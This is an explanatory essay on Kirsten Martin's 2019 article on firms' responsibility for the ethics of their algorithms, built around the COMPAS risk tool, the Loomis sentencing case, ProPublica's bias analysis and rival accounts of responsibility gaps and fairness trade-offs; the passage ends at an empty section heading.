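# Kirsten Martin's "Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms" (2019) and the responsibility of firms

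## The article, its author and the sentencing case behind it

Kirsten Martin's *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* (2019) is an article in the *Journal of Business Ethics* about the responsibility of firms that develop algorithms. It concerns the growing number of decisions that software helps make, including who gets a job, a promotion, a loan or a home, and which political advertisements and news stories people see. Martin asks whether a developer remains responsible for an algorithm once others use it and, if so, for what and on what moral grounds. She argues that developing firms are responsible for the values their algorithms carry and for how their designs divide a decision between people and software. If a firm's design keeps people from taking responsibility within a decision, she holds the firm accountable for the algorithm's ethical implications in use.

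"Algorithm" here has the usual definition, which Martin gives in *Designing Ethical Algorithms* (2019), a companion paper for managers: a sequence of computational steps that turns inputs into outputs. Martin includes everything from simple if-then rules to machine learning. An algorithm is "value-laden", and so not neutral, if it embodies judgments about what is good, fair or important. The accountable party is the one who must answer for a decision and its mistakes.

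Martin posted a first version on SSRN, an online repository for working papers, on 23 October 2017. The journal put the article online in June 2018 and printed it in December 2019 (volume 160, pages 835–850), so some scholars cite it as 2018 and others as 2019. The US National Science Foundation supported the research.

Martin has a bachelor's degree in industrial and operations engineering from the University of Michigan, and an MBA and a doctorate from the University of Virginia's business school, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kirsten Martin Appointed the H. John Heinz III Dean*. When the article appeared, she held a chair in business ethics at George Washington University and headed its department of strategic management and public policy. She later became professor of technology ethics at the University of Notre Dame and directed its technology ethics centre from 2021 to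 2023. Since July 2025 she has been dean of Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy. She has also been president of the Society for Business Ethics, has edited the technology section of the journal that published the article, and is on the programme committee of the Privacy Law Scholars Conference.

Martin has written about technology and ethics since at least 2004, when she and R. Edward Freeman published on how business ethicists separate the two. In 2015 she published on ethical problems in the big data industry. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) used a survey of short, systematically varied scenarios to find out when people regard a firm's algorithmic decisions as legitimate.

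### COMPAS and the Loomis case

The article's running example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The firm Northpointe, now part of Equivant, designed and sold it. According to Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion*, the tool dates from 1998 and has assessed over one million offenders. Martin builds much of her case on this example, as Léo Vacher's *Note de lecture, UE 902 EC 5* (2022), a student's summary and critique in French, shows.

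The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes how COMPAS works. The tool uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from one to ten, which rate the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. A separate part of the report lists needs, such as help with employment, housing or drug use. The risk scores are based on a comparison between the defendant and a group of people with similar records. They indicate how such people tend to behave, not the probability that this particular defendant will commit another crime.

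Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it as its statewide tool in 2012. Courts later used it in sentencing, a use that Northpointe specifically warned against, as Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) note in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*.

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and they charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Officials prepared a report for his sentencing that included an assessment from the COMPAS tool, which rated him high risk on all three scales. They also cautioned in the report that risk scores are not meant to be used to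 decide how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison.

The prosecution nevertheless urged the judge to use the scores, and he did. He told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision, and the risk assessment. He imposed sentences totaling eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

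For Martin's question, Northpointe was the developer, the court was the user and Loomis was the decision subject, the person others make a decision about. Neither the court nor Loomis could examine how COMPAS produced its scores, because Northpointe treated the algorithm as a trade secret. An executive of its parent company, quoted by Stanford Rewired, said the company does not release its algorithms because they are a core piece of the business. At a later hearing, David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that the court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

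An algorithm is inscrutable when users and decision subjects can hardly understand, question or correct it. Martin's companion paper lists several causes, including corporate secrecy, the specialised skill needed to read an algorithm, and the scale and complexity of machine learning. The obstacle Loomis complained of was secrecy, which the developer controls.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said that the tool's secrecy kept him from checking the accuracy of the information behind his sentence, that its scores described a group when he had a right to an individual sentence, and that it took his gender into account. The sentencing judge denied the request, saying he had used the scores only to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence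 without them. Nobody can test that claim, and it is a little hard to reconcile with the reasons he gave at sentencing.

On 13 July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. All seven justices agreed on the outcome, and two wrote separately. The court held that judges may consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, within certain limits. Other, independent factors supported Loomis's sentence, so the scores had not been decisive. The court also required warnings about the tool's limitations to accompany the scores, as Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported. In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

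The ruling settled how a judge may use a score but left open what Northpointe owed to Loomis, since the company was not a party. In Equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, the company later presented the decision as confirmation that the state could go on using COMPAS to aid judges in sentencing. One could argue that Northpointe owed Loomis very little because the courts had extended the tool to a purpose the firm had disclaimed, but that argument is weaker when a developer welcomes the use.

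### ProPublica's analysis and Northpointe's reply

Critics complained that the workings of COMPAS were secret and that its mistakes fell unequally on Black and white defendants. Loomis is white, so the second complaint was not his, and the two complaints need different evidence.

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published the evidence on COMPAS's mistakes two months before the Loomis ruling. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. The county uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so they kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage. They matched names and dates of birth to court and jail records and looked for new arrests within two years. To compare errors, they used 7,214 people with a long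 enough follow-up and treated any medium or high score (five or above) as a prediction of reoffending.

Such a prediction can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a person who gets the label wrongly, here a defendant with a medium or high score whom the police do not arrest again. A false negative is a person whom the label wrongly misses, here a defendant with a low score who does reoffend. ProPublica counted both:

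| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Share of medium and high scorers with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, 805 were false positives, a rate nearly twice that for white defendants. White defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have had a low score. In a separate statistical model that held prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender constant, ProPublica found that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

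COMPAS did worse at predicting violent crime. Only 20 percent of the people it marked as likely to commit a violent offence went on to do so. According to Vacher, Martin uses this figure to show that COMPAS is ineffective. Part of the explanation is that violent reoffending is rare. In the sample that ProPublica used to study the violence score, 652 of 4,020 defendants were violent reoffenders. When an outcome is that uncommon, even a fairly informative score will produce many false alarms. By another measure, the violence score had some value, though it was weak support for a decision about someone's liberty. Given two defendants at random, it ranked their risk in the right order 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

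Northpointe rejected the charge of bias. According to a later reply by ProPublica, it argued that the test sorts Black and white defendants correctly at about the same rate, so a score is equally informative about either group. ProPublica's own figures largely support this, since 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with medium or high scores were arrested again. Northpointe counted how many people with high scores reoffended, while ProPublica counted how many people who did not reoffend had high scores. A judge deciding how far to trust a score has reason to prefer the first measure, and a defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the second. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can treat them equally by both measures, a point that Vacher raises against Martin.

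*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had also made a mistake in building its main dataset, which left it with too many reoffenders and a two-year reoffending rate of 45.1 percent instead of 36.2 percent. The mistake distorts the figures behind Northpointe's defence, because the share of high scorers who reoffend depends on how many reoffenders the dataset contains. It barely affects the false positive rates, which involve only people who did not reoffend, so the racial gap in those rates remains after the correction. The Florida data cannot show how COMPAS performed in Wisconsin or what difference the scores made to anyone's sentence.

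### The views Martin wrote against

By the time Martin posted her first version, a pattern of unequal errors had been documented, the method was secret, and a court had ruled on the duties of judges but not the developer's. She presents her conclusion as running "counter to current arguments", and it conflicts with three positions. The first is that algorithms are neutral tools, which is close to Northpointe's claim, quoted in Pruss (2021), that "objective statistical assessments are, in fact, superior to human judgment". The second is that only the users of an algorithm are responsible for the decisions they make with it, which in Loomis's case would place all responsibility on the sentencing court. The third is that complex systems leave nobody answerable, a situation known as a responsibility gap. When a machine causes harm in such a case, the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated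 Decision Making* (2023) explains, it is hard to make a clear case against either the institution that deployed it or the people who built it.

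## Martin's argument that the developing firm is responsible

In *Ethics of Data and Analytics* (2022), a later textbook, Martin points out that people excuse an algorithm's developer when they blame its users or the algorithm itself, as in sentences that begin "The algorithm decided". In the 2019 article, she tries to return attention to the firm that developed the algorithm, and she begins by denying that algorithms are neutral.

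### How an algorithm carries values

Martin holds that algorithms create moral consequences, reinforce or undercut ethical principles, and enable or diminish people's rights and dignity. Vacher reports that Martin finds all three effects in COMPAS.

The consequences are the easiest to see, and Martin's evidence for them is ProPublica's analysis. Consequences alone are weak evidence of values, since a hammer has consequences too. Stronger evidence is that somebody had to decide how to trade one kind of error against another. *Designing Ethical Algorithms* observes that doctors would generally rather alarm a healthy patient than miss a cancer, while criminal courts lean towards sparing the innocent. A firm that decides where "medium risk" begins makes the same kind of choice, whether or not anyone there thinks of it as moral.

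COMPAS also conflicts with the ethical principle that people should answer only for their own conduct, because it uses facts that defendants cannot control, such as their parents' criminal history. A parent's record may well help to predict reoffending, but the companion paper classes its use as a "process mistake", an error in how someone reaches a decision, whatever the outcome. Similarly, a doctor would be wrong to consult the school grades of a patient's friends before making a diagnosis, even if the diagnosis turned out to be right.

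The damage to rights and dignity comes from secrecy, which keeps defendants from contesting the result. Vacher adds the less obvious harm that defendants cannot adapt their behaviour to earn a better score. Northpointe could fix much of this without changing any calculations. Martin's argument therefore has to cover the whole product as the firm sells it, including what the firm lets other people see, and not just the computation.

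### What happens to a responsibility when software takes over a task

Martin also argues that an algorithm changes who does what within a decision. She draws here on two sociologists of technology, Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour.

Akrich (1992), in *The De-Scription of Technical Objects*, argues that innovators "inscribe" a vision of the world, or a prediction about it, in the technical content of what they make. She calls the result a script, which, like a film script, has parts for people to play. Designers, she says, assume users with particular tastes, skills, motives and political prejudices. The script of COMPAS has a part for an official who reads a number from one to ten and acts on it, but none for a defendant who disputes the weights. According to Vacher, Martin also takes from Akrich the point that a technology is very hard to change once it is in use, so later designers carry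 on the biases of earlier ones without noticing.

The designers could have written a different script. Bijker and Law (1992), in *Shaping Technology/Building Society*, the volume that contains both sociologists' chapters, insist that technologies "might have been otherwise". They begin with an elevated motorway in Oakland, California, that collapsed in the earthquake of 1989. Its concrete pillars had vertical reinforcing rods but no spiral ones. Engineers knew this and feared a collapse, but a lack of funds, which came from political decisions about taxes and priorities, had delayed strengthening the pillars. The weakness of the pillars was therefore partly the result of choices, not a purely technical fact, and one can ask the people who made those choices for their reasons.

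Latour contributes an account of the duties that people hand over to machines. The title of Latour (1992), *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, refers to some physicists' claim that the universe contains too little mass to balance cosmologists' accounts of it. Latour thinks sociologists face a similar shortfall, because conscience and social norms look too weak to explain how well people behave. He finds the missing morality in objects, such as a car with an alarm so unbearable that the driver gives in and fastens the seat belt.

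Latour's main example is a door in Paris that has to be closed in winter, though visitors forget. The building's managers can hire a porter, who may fall asleep on the job, or fit a spring. Latour says we can see what a device does by imagining what people would have to do without it. He calls handing this work to a device "delegation". But the spring does only part of the porter's job. A powerful spring slams the door, and visitors who do not know the door get bloody noses. A porter would have had a duty not to hurt them. Vacher says that Martin uses this kind of case to show that, when a device replaces the porter, this duty passes into the choices designers make about the door, often without realising they are making them.

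Latour's test works well on COMPAS. Without the tool, an official would have to read the defendant's file, estimate the risk and, if challenged, explain the estimate to the judge. With the tool, the official can't explain the estimate because the method is secret, and Northpointe refuses to explain it.

Martin concludes that firms are responsible for the values in their algorithms and also for designing "who-does-what" in the decision. Latour's argument does not fully support this conclusion, because it is about how societies keep order and leaves open who should answer for the bloody nose. Martin needs moral grounds of her own to show that a firm must answer for a duty that now lies in the design.

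### Why the duty falls on the firm

*Designing Ethical Algorithms* offers three such grounds: the developer's position, its entry into a community, and the professional role of the people who write the software.

Martin's argument from position is that whoever builds an algorithm determines how people will be able to find and correct its mistakes, and that nobody else can make up for it later if the builders neglect this. She compares the duty to a doctor's obligation to give aid. The comparison is imperfect, but the difference strengthens her argument, because the developer made the algorithm that needs watching, while a doctor who comes across an accident did not cause it.

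A firm also joins a community when it sells there. Universities, employers and courts all have norms about how to make decisions, and a firm that chooses to sell to them takes on an obligation to learn and respect those norms. Martin calls this a social contract argument. It implies that a firm such as Northpointe, which will not make its algorithm understandable, should not sell it where due process is the norm.

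The professional argument starts from the philosopher Richard Rudner's 1953 claim that scientists make value judgments when they do science. Martin says the same of computer scientists. She wants to widen the idea of a good computer scientist to include designing how people will govern the algorithm once it is in use.

In Vacher's account, the 2019 article bases the firm's responsibility on community and on something close to position. The firm is responsible for its design and for the moral choices in it, whether or not it made them knowingly. By selling the algorithm, it agrees to take part in the decision and can no longer claim to be an outsider. It must also make its code as open as it can and explain the choices behind the design. Vacher mentions no appeal to professional identity, which belongs to the companion paper, but a version of it appears in an editorial from the same year,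 *Business and the Ethical Implications of Technology*. There, Martin, Shilton and Smith (2019) use Rudner to argue that engineers who ignore values still make moral decisions, but without any ethical analysis. They also look to firms because outside oversight of new technology hardly existed. That reason weakens as regulators appear, though firms still control their own designs.

These grounds do not bind Northpointe equally. Its position as designer is the same wherever anyone uses COMPAS. Its obligations as a member of a community depend on which community it joined. Because it designed the tool for corrections departments and warned against using it in sentencing, its clearest obligations on this ground are to the people those departments supervise. Professional duty falls first on individual programmers, and extending it to their employer requires a further argument. Northpointe's responsibility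 to someone in Loomis's situation therefore has to rest mainly on its position as designer.

### The argument from inscrutability

So far the firm answers for what it put into its product. Martin's most distinctive claim goes further, to what happens after the sale. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Important decisions carry responsibilities, such as catching and correcting mistakes, and these do not disappear when an algorithm takes over part of the work.
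2. The developer's design determines how far people can still take on those responsibilities.
3. Some designs prevent people from taking them on, and the developer could have designed the algorithm differently.
4. Whoever avoidably prevents others from taking on a responsibility takes it on.
5. Therefore, a developer that designs an algorithm in this way is accountable for its ethical implications in use.

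Premise 1 comes from Latour and premise 2 from Akrich. Premise 3 is a factual claim that one has to check for each product. The moral conclusion depends on premise 4. Someone could accept the other premises and say that Northpointe behaved badly in making its tool so hard to question, but still hold that only the judge is responsible for the sentence, or that nobody is.

Ordinary cases lend the premise some support. Suppose a landlord keeps the only key to the room with the building's water valve. When a pipe bursts, the tenants cannot shut off the water. Stopping leaks was their job before he locked the room, but it would be odd for him to reply that it still is. He is now responsible for stopping the leak, even though he never agreed to be on call. This helps explain a puzzling phrase in the companion paper's abstract, that developers of inscrutable algorithms "may voluntarily take on accountability".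 Northpointe chose to keep its method to itself, and on premise 4 it is accountable because of that choice, even though it did not volunteer to answer for anyone's sentence.

The word "avoidably" also matters, since a landlord who lost the key in a fire would be in a different position. COMPAS easily meets this condition because trade secrecy was a business decision. The condition is harder to meet when the obstacle is the complexity of machine learning, and critics press Martin on this. In *Designing Ethical Algorithms*, Martin holds that inscrutability is rarely justifiable. She distrusts companies that answer questions with "it's complicated", a reply she associates with Enron and mortgage-backed securities.

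Even if all the premises hold, they support a narrower conclusion than the one Martin draws. They show that Northpointe is responsible for what its design kept others from doing, such as checking the weights. The judge in Loomis's case could still decide how much the score should count, or ignore it. To show that the firm is responsible for everything that followed from the score, Martin would also have to show that the secrecy impaired the judge's decision about how to use it. This is plausible, because it is hard to know how much an unexplained score should count.

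### Designing for mistakes

*Designing Ethical Algorithms* turns this reasoning into advice for managers. Martin writes that every way of making decisions produces mistakes, and that a mistake need not be unethical, but it is unethical to leave mistakes ungoverned. She asks whether the people who use an algorithm can identify, judge and correct its mistakes.

An algorithm's mistakes can be hard to identify. An employer that turns away a good applicant rarely finds out, because the applicant goes to work somewhere else. Martin cites the writer Cathy O'Neil's observation that Amazon works hard to find the customers its marketing algorithms wrongly passed over, which suggests that firms can find such errors if they build in a way to look for them.

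Judging a mistake means deciding whether it matters and which kind of mistake is worse, and the answer can change within a single process. A company may want to interview some weak candidates for the sake of diversity, but when it makes a final offer, it may most want to avoid a bad hire.

A machine learning system's mistakes have to be corrected in its training data as well as in the individual case. If wrong answers go back into the data uncorrected, later versions of the system will learn from them.

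Martin names two features of a design that make this work possible. "Social embeddedness" means that users can set a result beside comparable decisions. A risk tool could show how a defendant's score compares with those of others who committed the same crime or live in the same state, and could let the judge change an input to see what happens to the score. In Loomis's case the court did not even know which state the comparison group came from. "Reflection" means that users can go back, challenge a result and change how they reach the next one. Responsibility depends on the combination:

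| | Users cannot revisit and correct results | Users can revisit and correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Users cannot compare and assess results | The algorithm is a black box. The developer bears high responsibility, and the user is relieved of the burden. | Users could fix mistakes but cannot easily find them. |
| Users can compare and assess results | Users can find mistakes but cannot fix them. | Users treat the algorithm as fallible. The developer bears low responsibility, and the burden shifts to the user. |

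Martin describes the algorithms in the two mixed cells as not useful and does not say who is responsible for them. By the logic of premise 4, the developer should be responsible for whichever step its design blocks. The scheme also lets firms legitimately shed responsibility by building a product that people can question. Martin wants firms to have this incentive, provided that people can question the product in practice. A comparison screen that judges have no time to open would make them formally responsible without giving them a usable way to question the product.

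Martin uses a chart she calls a threshold model to show how large a role an algorithm should have in a decision. The horizontal axis shows how important the decision is in society, from minimal to pivotal, and the vertical axis shows how large the algorithm's role is. The more important the decision, the smaller the algorithm's role should be and the more a person should be able to take responsibility. Placing a cereal advertisement is near the minimal end, and imprisonment, health care and credit are towards the pivotal end. An algorithm's technical sophistication does not determine whether its role is too large. A handful of if-then rules can have too large a role, while IBM's Watson, as Martin describes its use in medicine, has an acceptable one because doctors still make the diagnosis.

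An algorithm can cross the threshold without any change to its code if the decision becomes more important. Martin's example is Facebook. After complaints that its trending news leaned liberal, the company removed the employees who had been checking stories and left the selection to the algorithm. This enlarged the algorithm's role just as the public was coming to depend on the site for news, which is the wrong direction on Martin's chart.

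She also puts COMPAS over the line, since sentencing is pivotal and the tool gives a court little means of comparing or revisiting its scores. A redesign could bring it back. Rules for users could also do this to some extent, as the limits and warnings that the Wisconsin Supreme Court imposed reduce the role of the scores without changing the software. However, the model has no units, so people cannot use the chart to settle disagreements about whether a given tool is over the line.

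In the case of Catherine Taylor, which Martin takes from books by O'Neil and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, an algorithm's role changed from one decision to the next. Taylor applied for a job at the Red Cross, and software that compiles dossiers on applicants attached damaging facts about another person to her name. The Red Cross turned her down. Getting a job matters a great deal to the applicant, and the dossier in effect decided the outcome, so the decision belongs high up on the chart and well to the right. The false match later led to the rejection of her application for federal housing too, but this time an official questioned whether the software had identified the right person. Housing is no less important than a job, so the decision's place on the horizontal axis hardly changes, but the algorithm's role shrinks and the decision moves down. Martin considers this the appropriate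 division of labour for a decision about a social good. The official's question may have helped only Taylor's housing application, because unless someone also corrected the file, the next employer to order a dossier would have received the same false match.

The official did this without any redesign of the software, which is a little awkward for Martin. She says that developers fix an algorithm's role when they design it, but here the role depended on whether the user was willing to doubt the result. If the Red Cross staff could have checked the match as the official did, the design did not prevent them from taking responsibility, and by Martin's own argument much of the blame for the lost job stays with the employer. If the dossier gave them no way to check, the blame moves to the firm that supplied it.

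## Objections and rival answers about who is responsible

Machines that even their makers cannot predict are a harder test of Martin's argument than COMPAS.

### Machines that go on learning after the sale

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The maker of an ordinary machine hands over control by giving the operator instructions that describe how it will behave. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle normally is therefore responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

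A machine that learns while in use fits neither description. One of Matthias's examples is software that runs the lifts in an office tower and keeps adjusting to the traffic. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, then unlearn this afterwards. It learns by trial and error, so errors are part of how it works. Suppose it strands an executive for half an hour and the company loses a deal. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the lifts would do. Matthias concludes that blaming either would be unjust. He also thinks society cannot do without such machines, so he sees a responsibility gap.

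This argument is good for the half-hour wait but weaker for the decision to sell the lifts. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still have to answer for selling them without properly advertising the dangers, but sets this aside as "a different point". It is close to Martin's main point, since she bases a firm's responsibility on what it designs and sells.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, make this reply using another of Matthias's examples. A robot pet learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and it runs into a child. Nobody at the company chose the gallop, but people there chose to sell a toy that was unpredictable and big enough to knock a child over. They add that a manufacturer that pleaded a responsibility gap would be hiding its own part in the accident.

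Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, goes further and denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, summarise her argument as being that a gap can arise only if people decide to build and deploy systems that leave one. Martin and colleagues cite her when they describe the gap as an "abdication of responsibility", which is something people do.

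Matthias would answer that nobody has this choice, because no simpler machine could run the lifts in a ninety-floor building or steer a vehicle on Mars. He may be right about lifts, but judges sentenced people for centuries without risk scores. Johnson's argument is therefore strongest where software takes over work that people were already doing, as it does in most of Martin's examples.

Matthias has since moved some way towards Martin's position. In The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), he warns that the gap is becoming an "abyss", but he also wants society to hold companies such as Google and Apple to account. The interviewer raised the philosopher John Danaher's suggestion that gaps can sometimes be good. When doctors have too few ventilators, for example, any choice they make leaves a moral stain, and a machine could spare them that. Matthias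 replied that dice would be better, because an AI's choice reflects the ideology of the country it comes from and looks impartial only because people cannot see how it was made. If he is right, somebody put values into the output, and one can ask that person about them even if nobody foresaw the particular result.

### Users who hide behind the algorithm

Another rival view places responsibility on users alone. A judge passes the sentence and an employer makes the hire, and both are free to disregard a score. Rubel, Castro and Pham supply the best support for this view with their idea of "agency laundering". By their definition, an agent launders its agency when five things are true:

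1. The agent is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It gives something else, such as a committee or an algorithm, a causal part in what happens there.
3. It presents that other thing as neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the job.
4. In doing so, it obscures how much of the outcome is its own doing.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for events it is responsible for.

Their simplest example, which involves no software, is a university department head who wants to abolish a subject without facing the anger of the people who teach it. The head hands the decision to a committee packed with colleagues who want the same thing, and when the teachers complain, says it was the committee's decision. The fifth condition separates this from honest delegation. A head who sets up a committee because they believe in democratic government owes the department an explanation for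 doing so, but is not hiding a decision of their own.

Their main public example is Houston's school district, which used a scoring system called EVAAS to decide which teachers to dismiss. The district defended it as a reliable measure of students' progress. But students' progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it, and the American Statistical Association pointed out in 2014 that most studies find this contribution to be small. In practice, nobody could audit a score either, because each one depended on so many others that recalculating one meant recalculating them all. The district told teachers it was dismissing them for being ineffective, which the scores could not establish.

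Rubel and his co-authors hold the Houston school district responsible. Martin, in her companion paper, instead places high responsibility on the developer of a black box and relieves the user of the burden. By that reasoning, the district would have reduced its own responsibility by buying a tool that nobody could check. This can't be right, since the district chose the tool and could have kept judging its teachers in other ways.

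One can repair Martin's scheme by dropping the assumption that one party's responsibility shrinks as another's grows. EVAAS's supplier would then answer for selling scores that teachers could not contest, and the district would answer for dismissing people because of them. This reconstruction departs from what Martin says about black boxes, but it fits her main argument that a developer becomes accountable for what it prevented others from doing. That argument gives no reason to excuse a user who knowingly bought a system that imposed those limits, so the idea of agency laundering fills a gap in her view more than it challenges it.

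The idea also applies to developers. In 2017, ProPublica found that Facebook's automated system let advertisers target people in a category called "Jew hater" and suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues class this as laundering, because Facebook had built the system and saved money by leaving it largely unsupervised.

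They do not think the court laundered its agency in Loomis's case. The Wisconsin Supreme Court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to have independent reasons for a sentence, so judges can no longer say that the computer decided. The ruling makes judges answerable for the sentence but does not give them the means to check a score. On Martin's argument, Northpointe remains accountable for the score.

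### Whether "the firm" is one agent

The discussion so far has assumed a single developer to hold responsible. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and she described four barriers to restoring it: many people contribute to a system ("many hands"), people excuse errors as inevitable "bugs", they blame the computer, and the industry has succeeded in owning software while disclaiming liability for it. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) apply these barriers to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*.

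The problem of many hands is the most serious one for Martin's argument. One team may define the task for a machine learning product and gather the data, a second may choose a type of model, and a third may train many versions and keep the one that tests best. The developers often start from a general-purpose model that another company trained, and others monitor the product in use. A bias can enter with the data and grow when someone selects the final version, so no single contribution looks like the cause of the harm.

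Assigning responsibility is manageable within one company. Rubel and his co-authors argue that a firm's responsibility does not reduce to that of any individual programmer. Ferreira (2020), in *Technology-Mediated Communication As Co-Production Between Humans and Machines*, helps to explain why with a test borrowed from the philosopher Stephanie Collins. A group can bear duties of its own if it has a procedure for making decisions, can take moral considerations into account, and assigns roles to members who influence the procedure and commit themselves to its results. An ordinary firm meets these conditions. A data broker, a model maker and a software company that deal with one another only through licences usually would not meet them as a group, because they have no common procedure for making decisions, so "the developer" may not be a single agent.

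Martin's argument can still work if one applies it to each company in the supply chain, though this too is a reconstruction. The company that sells the finished product decides what a court will see on the screen and is accountable for that decision. If the company that trained the underlying model refuses to say what data it used, the seller is itself a user who cannot check a component, and the company that trained the model is accountable for that obstacle. Cooper and colleagues similarly say that if the creator of a general-purpose model does not make its intended use clear, the creator could bear part of the blame for later harm. They regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

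However, a defendant might then get several partial answers but no complete one. Cooper and co-authors suggest strict liability for some harms, which would compensate victims by making the party best placed to prevent a harm pay for it without proof of fault. But they distinguish paying for a harm from answering for it, and payment would not tell a defendant why a tool gave him a score of eight.

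### Opacity and unfairness that firms cannot remove

Vacher objects that Martin blames firms for things beyond their power. He relies on Jenna Burrell's 2016 distinction between three kinds of opacity. An algorithm may be opaque because its owner restricts access to it, because people lack the skill to read it, or because machine learning works in ways that do not match human reasoning. Vacher accepts that a firm can do something about the first two by publishing and explaining its algorithm, but says it can sometimes do nothing about the third. He adds that a justification of one person's result, which is what someone like Loomis needs, is the hardest thing to provide.

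In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira questions whether this kind of opacity is objectionable. A child who keeps away from a hot stove only because her parents told her to is just as safe as one who understands burns. Patients follow medical advice they could not check without years of training. People gain a great deal by dividing the work of deliberation, and Ferreira would judge an inscrutable process by whether it achieves what people want from it.

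That test works poorly in sentencing because a court cannot observe whether a person it has imprisoned would have reoffended if released, so many of the most important mistakes go undetected. Ferreira also says that people can hold both developers and their clients to account for the data they train an algorithm on, the goals they set for it and the role they give it.

Kroll's *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018) answers the objection about complexity more directly. He points out that aircraft systems are also complex, yet their makers give robust guarantees of safety. He calls it malpractice to apply learning software to data without first working out what the result should capture. He thinks people need evidence that a system is fit for its purpose more than they need an explanation of each result. This gives Martin a more realistic demand to make of firms, but it does not fully answer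 Vacher, because a defendant can know how often a tool is wrong without knowing why it gave him a high score.

Martin would draw on her argument about communities to reply that a firm can choose whether to sell a method to courts, even if the method's opacity is unavoidable.

Vacher's other objection is the conflict between fairness measures that divided ProPublica and Northpointe. His source is a 2016 paper by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. To illustrate the conflict, suppose there are two groups of 100 people, with 50 future reoffenders in group A and 20 in group B. In each group, a tool flags 60 percent of the reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend.

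| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 30 | 12 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 20 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a flag. The general relation is:

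false positive rate = *c* × (1 − *p*)/*p* × *r*/(1 − *r*)

Here *c* is the share of reoffenders the tool flags, *p* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *r* is the group's reoffending rate. If *c* and *p* are the same for both groups, only the last term differs. It is 1 for group A (50/50) and one quarter for group B (20/80). A more accurate tool would lower both false positive rates, but group A's would remain four times group B's until there were no false positives.

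In ProPublica's Florida figures, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. If *c* and *p* were the same for both groups, this difference would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS gave medium or high scores to 72 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended but only 52 percent of the white ones. These numbers are rough because the dataset contained too many reoffenders, but they suggest that differing arrest rates account for much but not all of the gap.

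Vacher infers that firms cannot always be responsible for unfairness they are unable to remove. But the conflict between fairness measures does not determine which one a sentencing tool ought to satisfy, so somebody still has to choose which unfairness to accept. Northpointe could have narrowed the gap by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, though it would then have missed more reoffenders among them and treated equal scores unequally. It may have had good reasons not to do this, and Martin wants firms to give such reasons. Cooper and her co-authors complain that Northpointe instead cited the conflict, and one measure by which its tool looked unbiased, as evidence that it was blameless.

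Vacher is more persuasive when he says that firms should not carry this responsibility alone. How many people to detain wrongly to catch one more reoffender is a public question, and he wants the state to set the terms before firms are held responsible for the moral consequences. But a firm that sells a tool before the state has acted has already made that choice, and it can at least disclose it.

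### Explanations and human reviewers who take the blame

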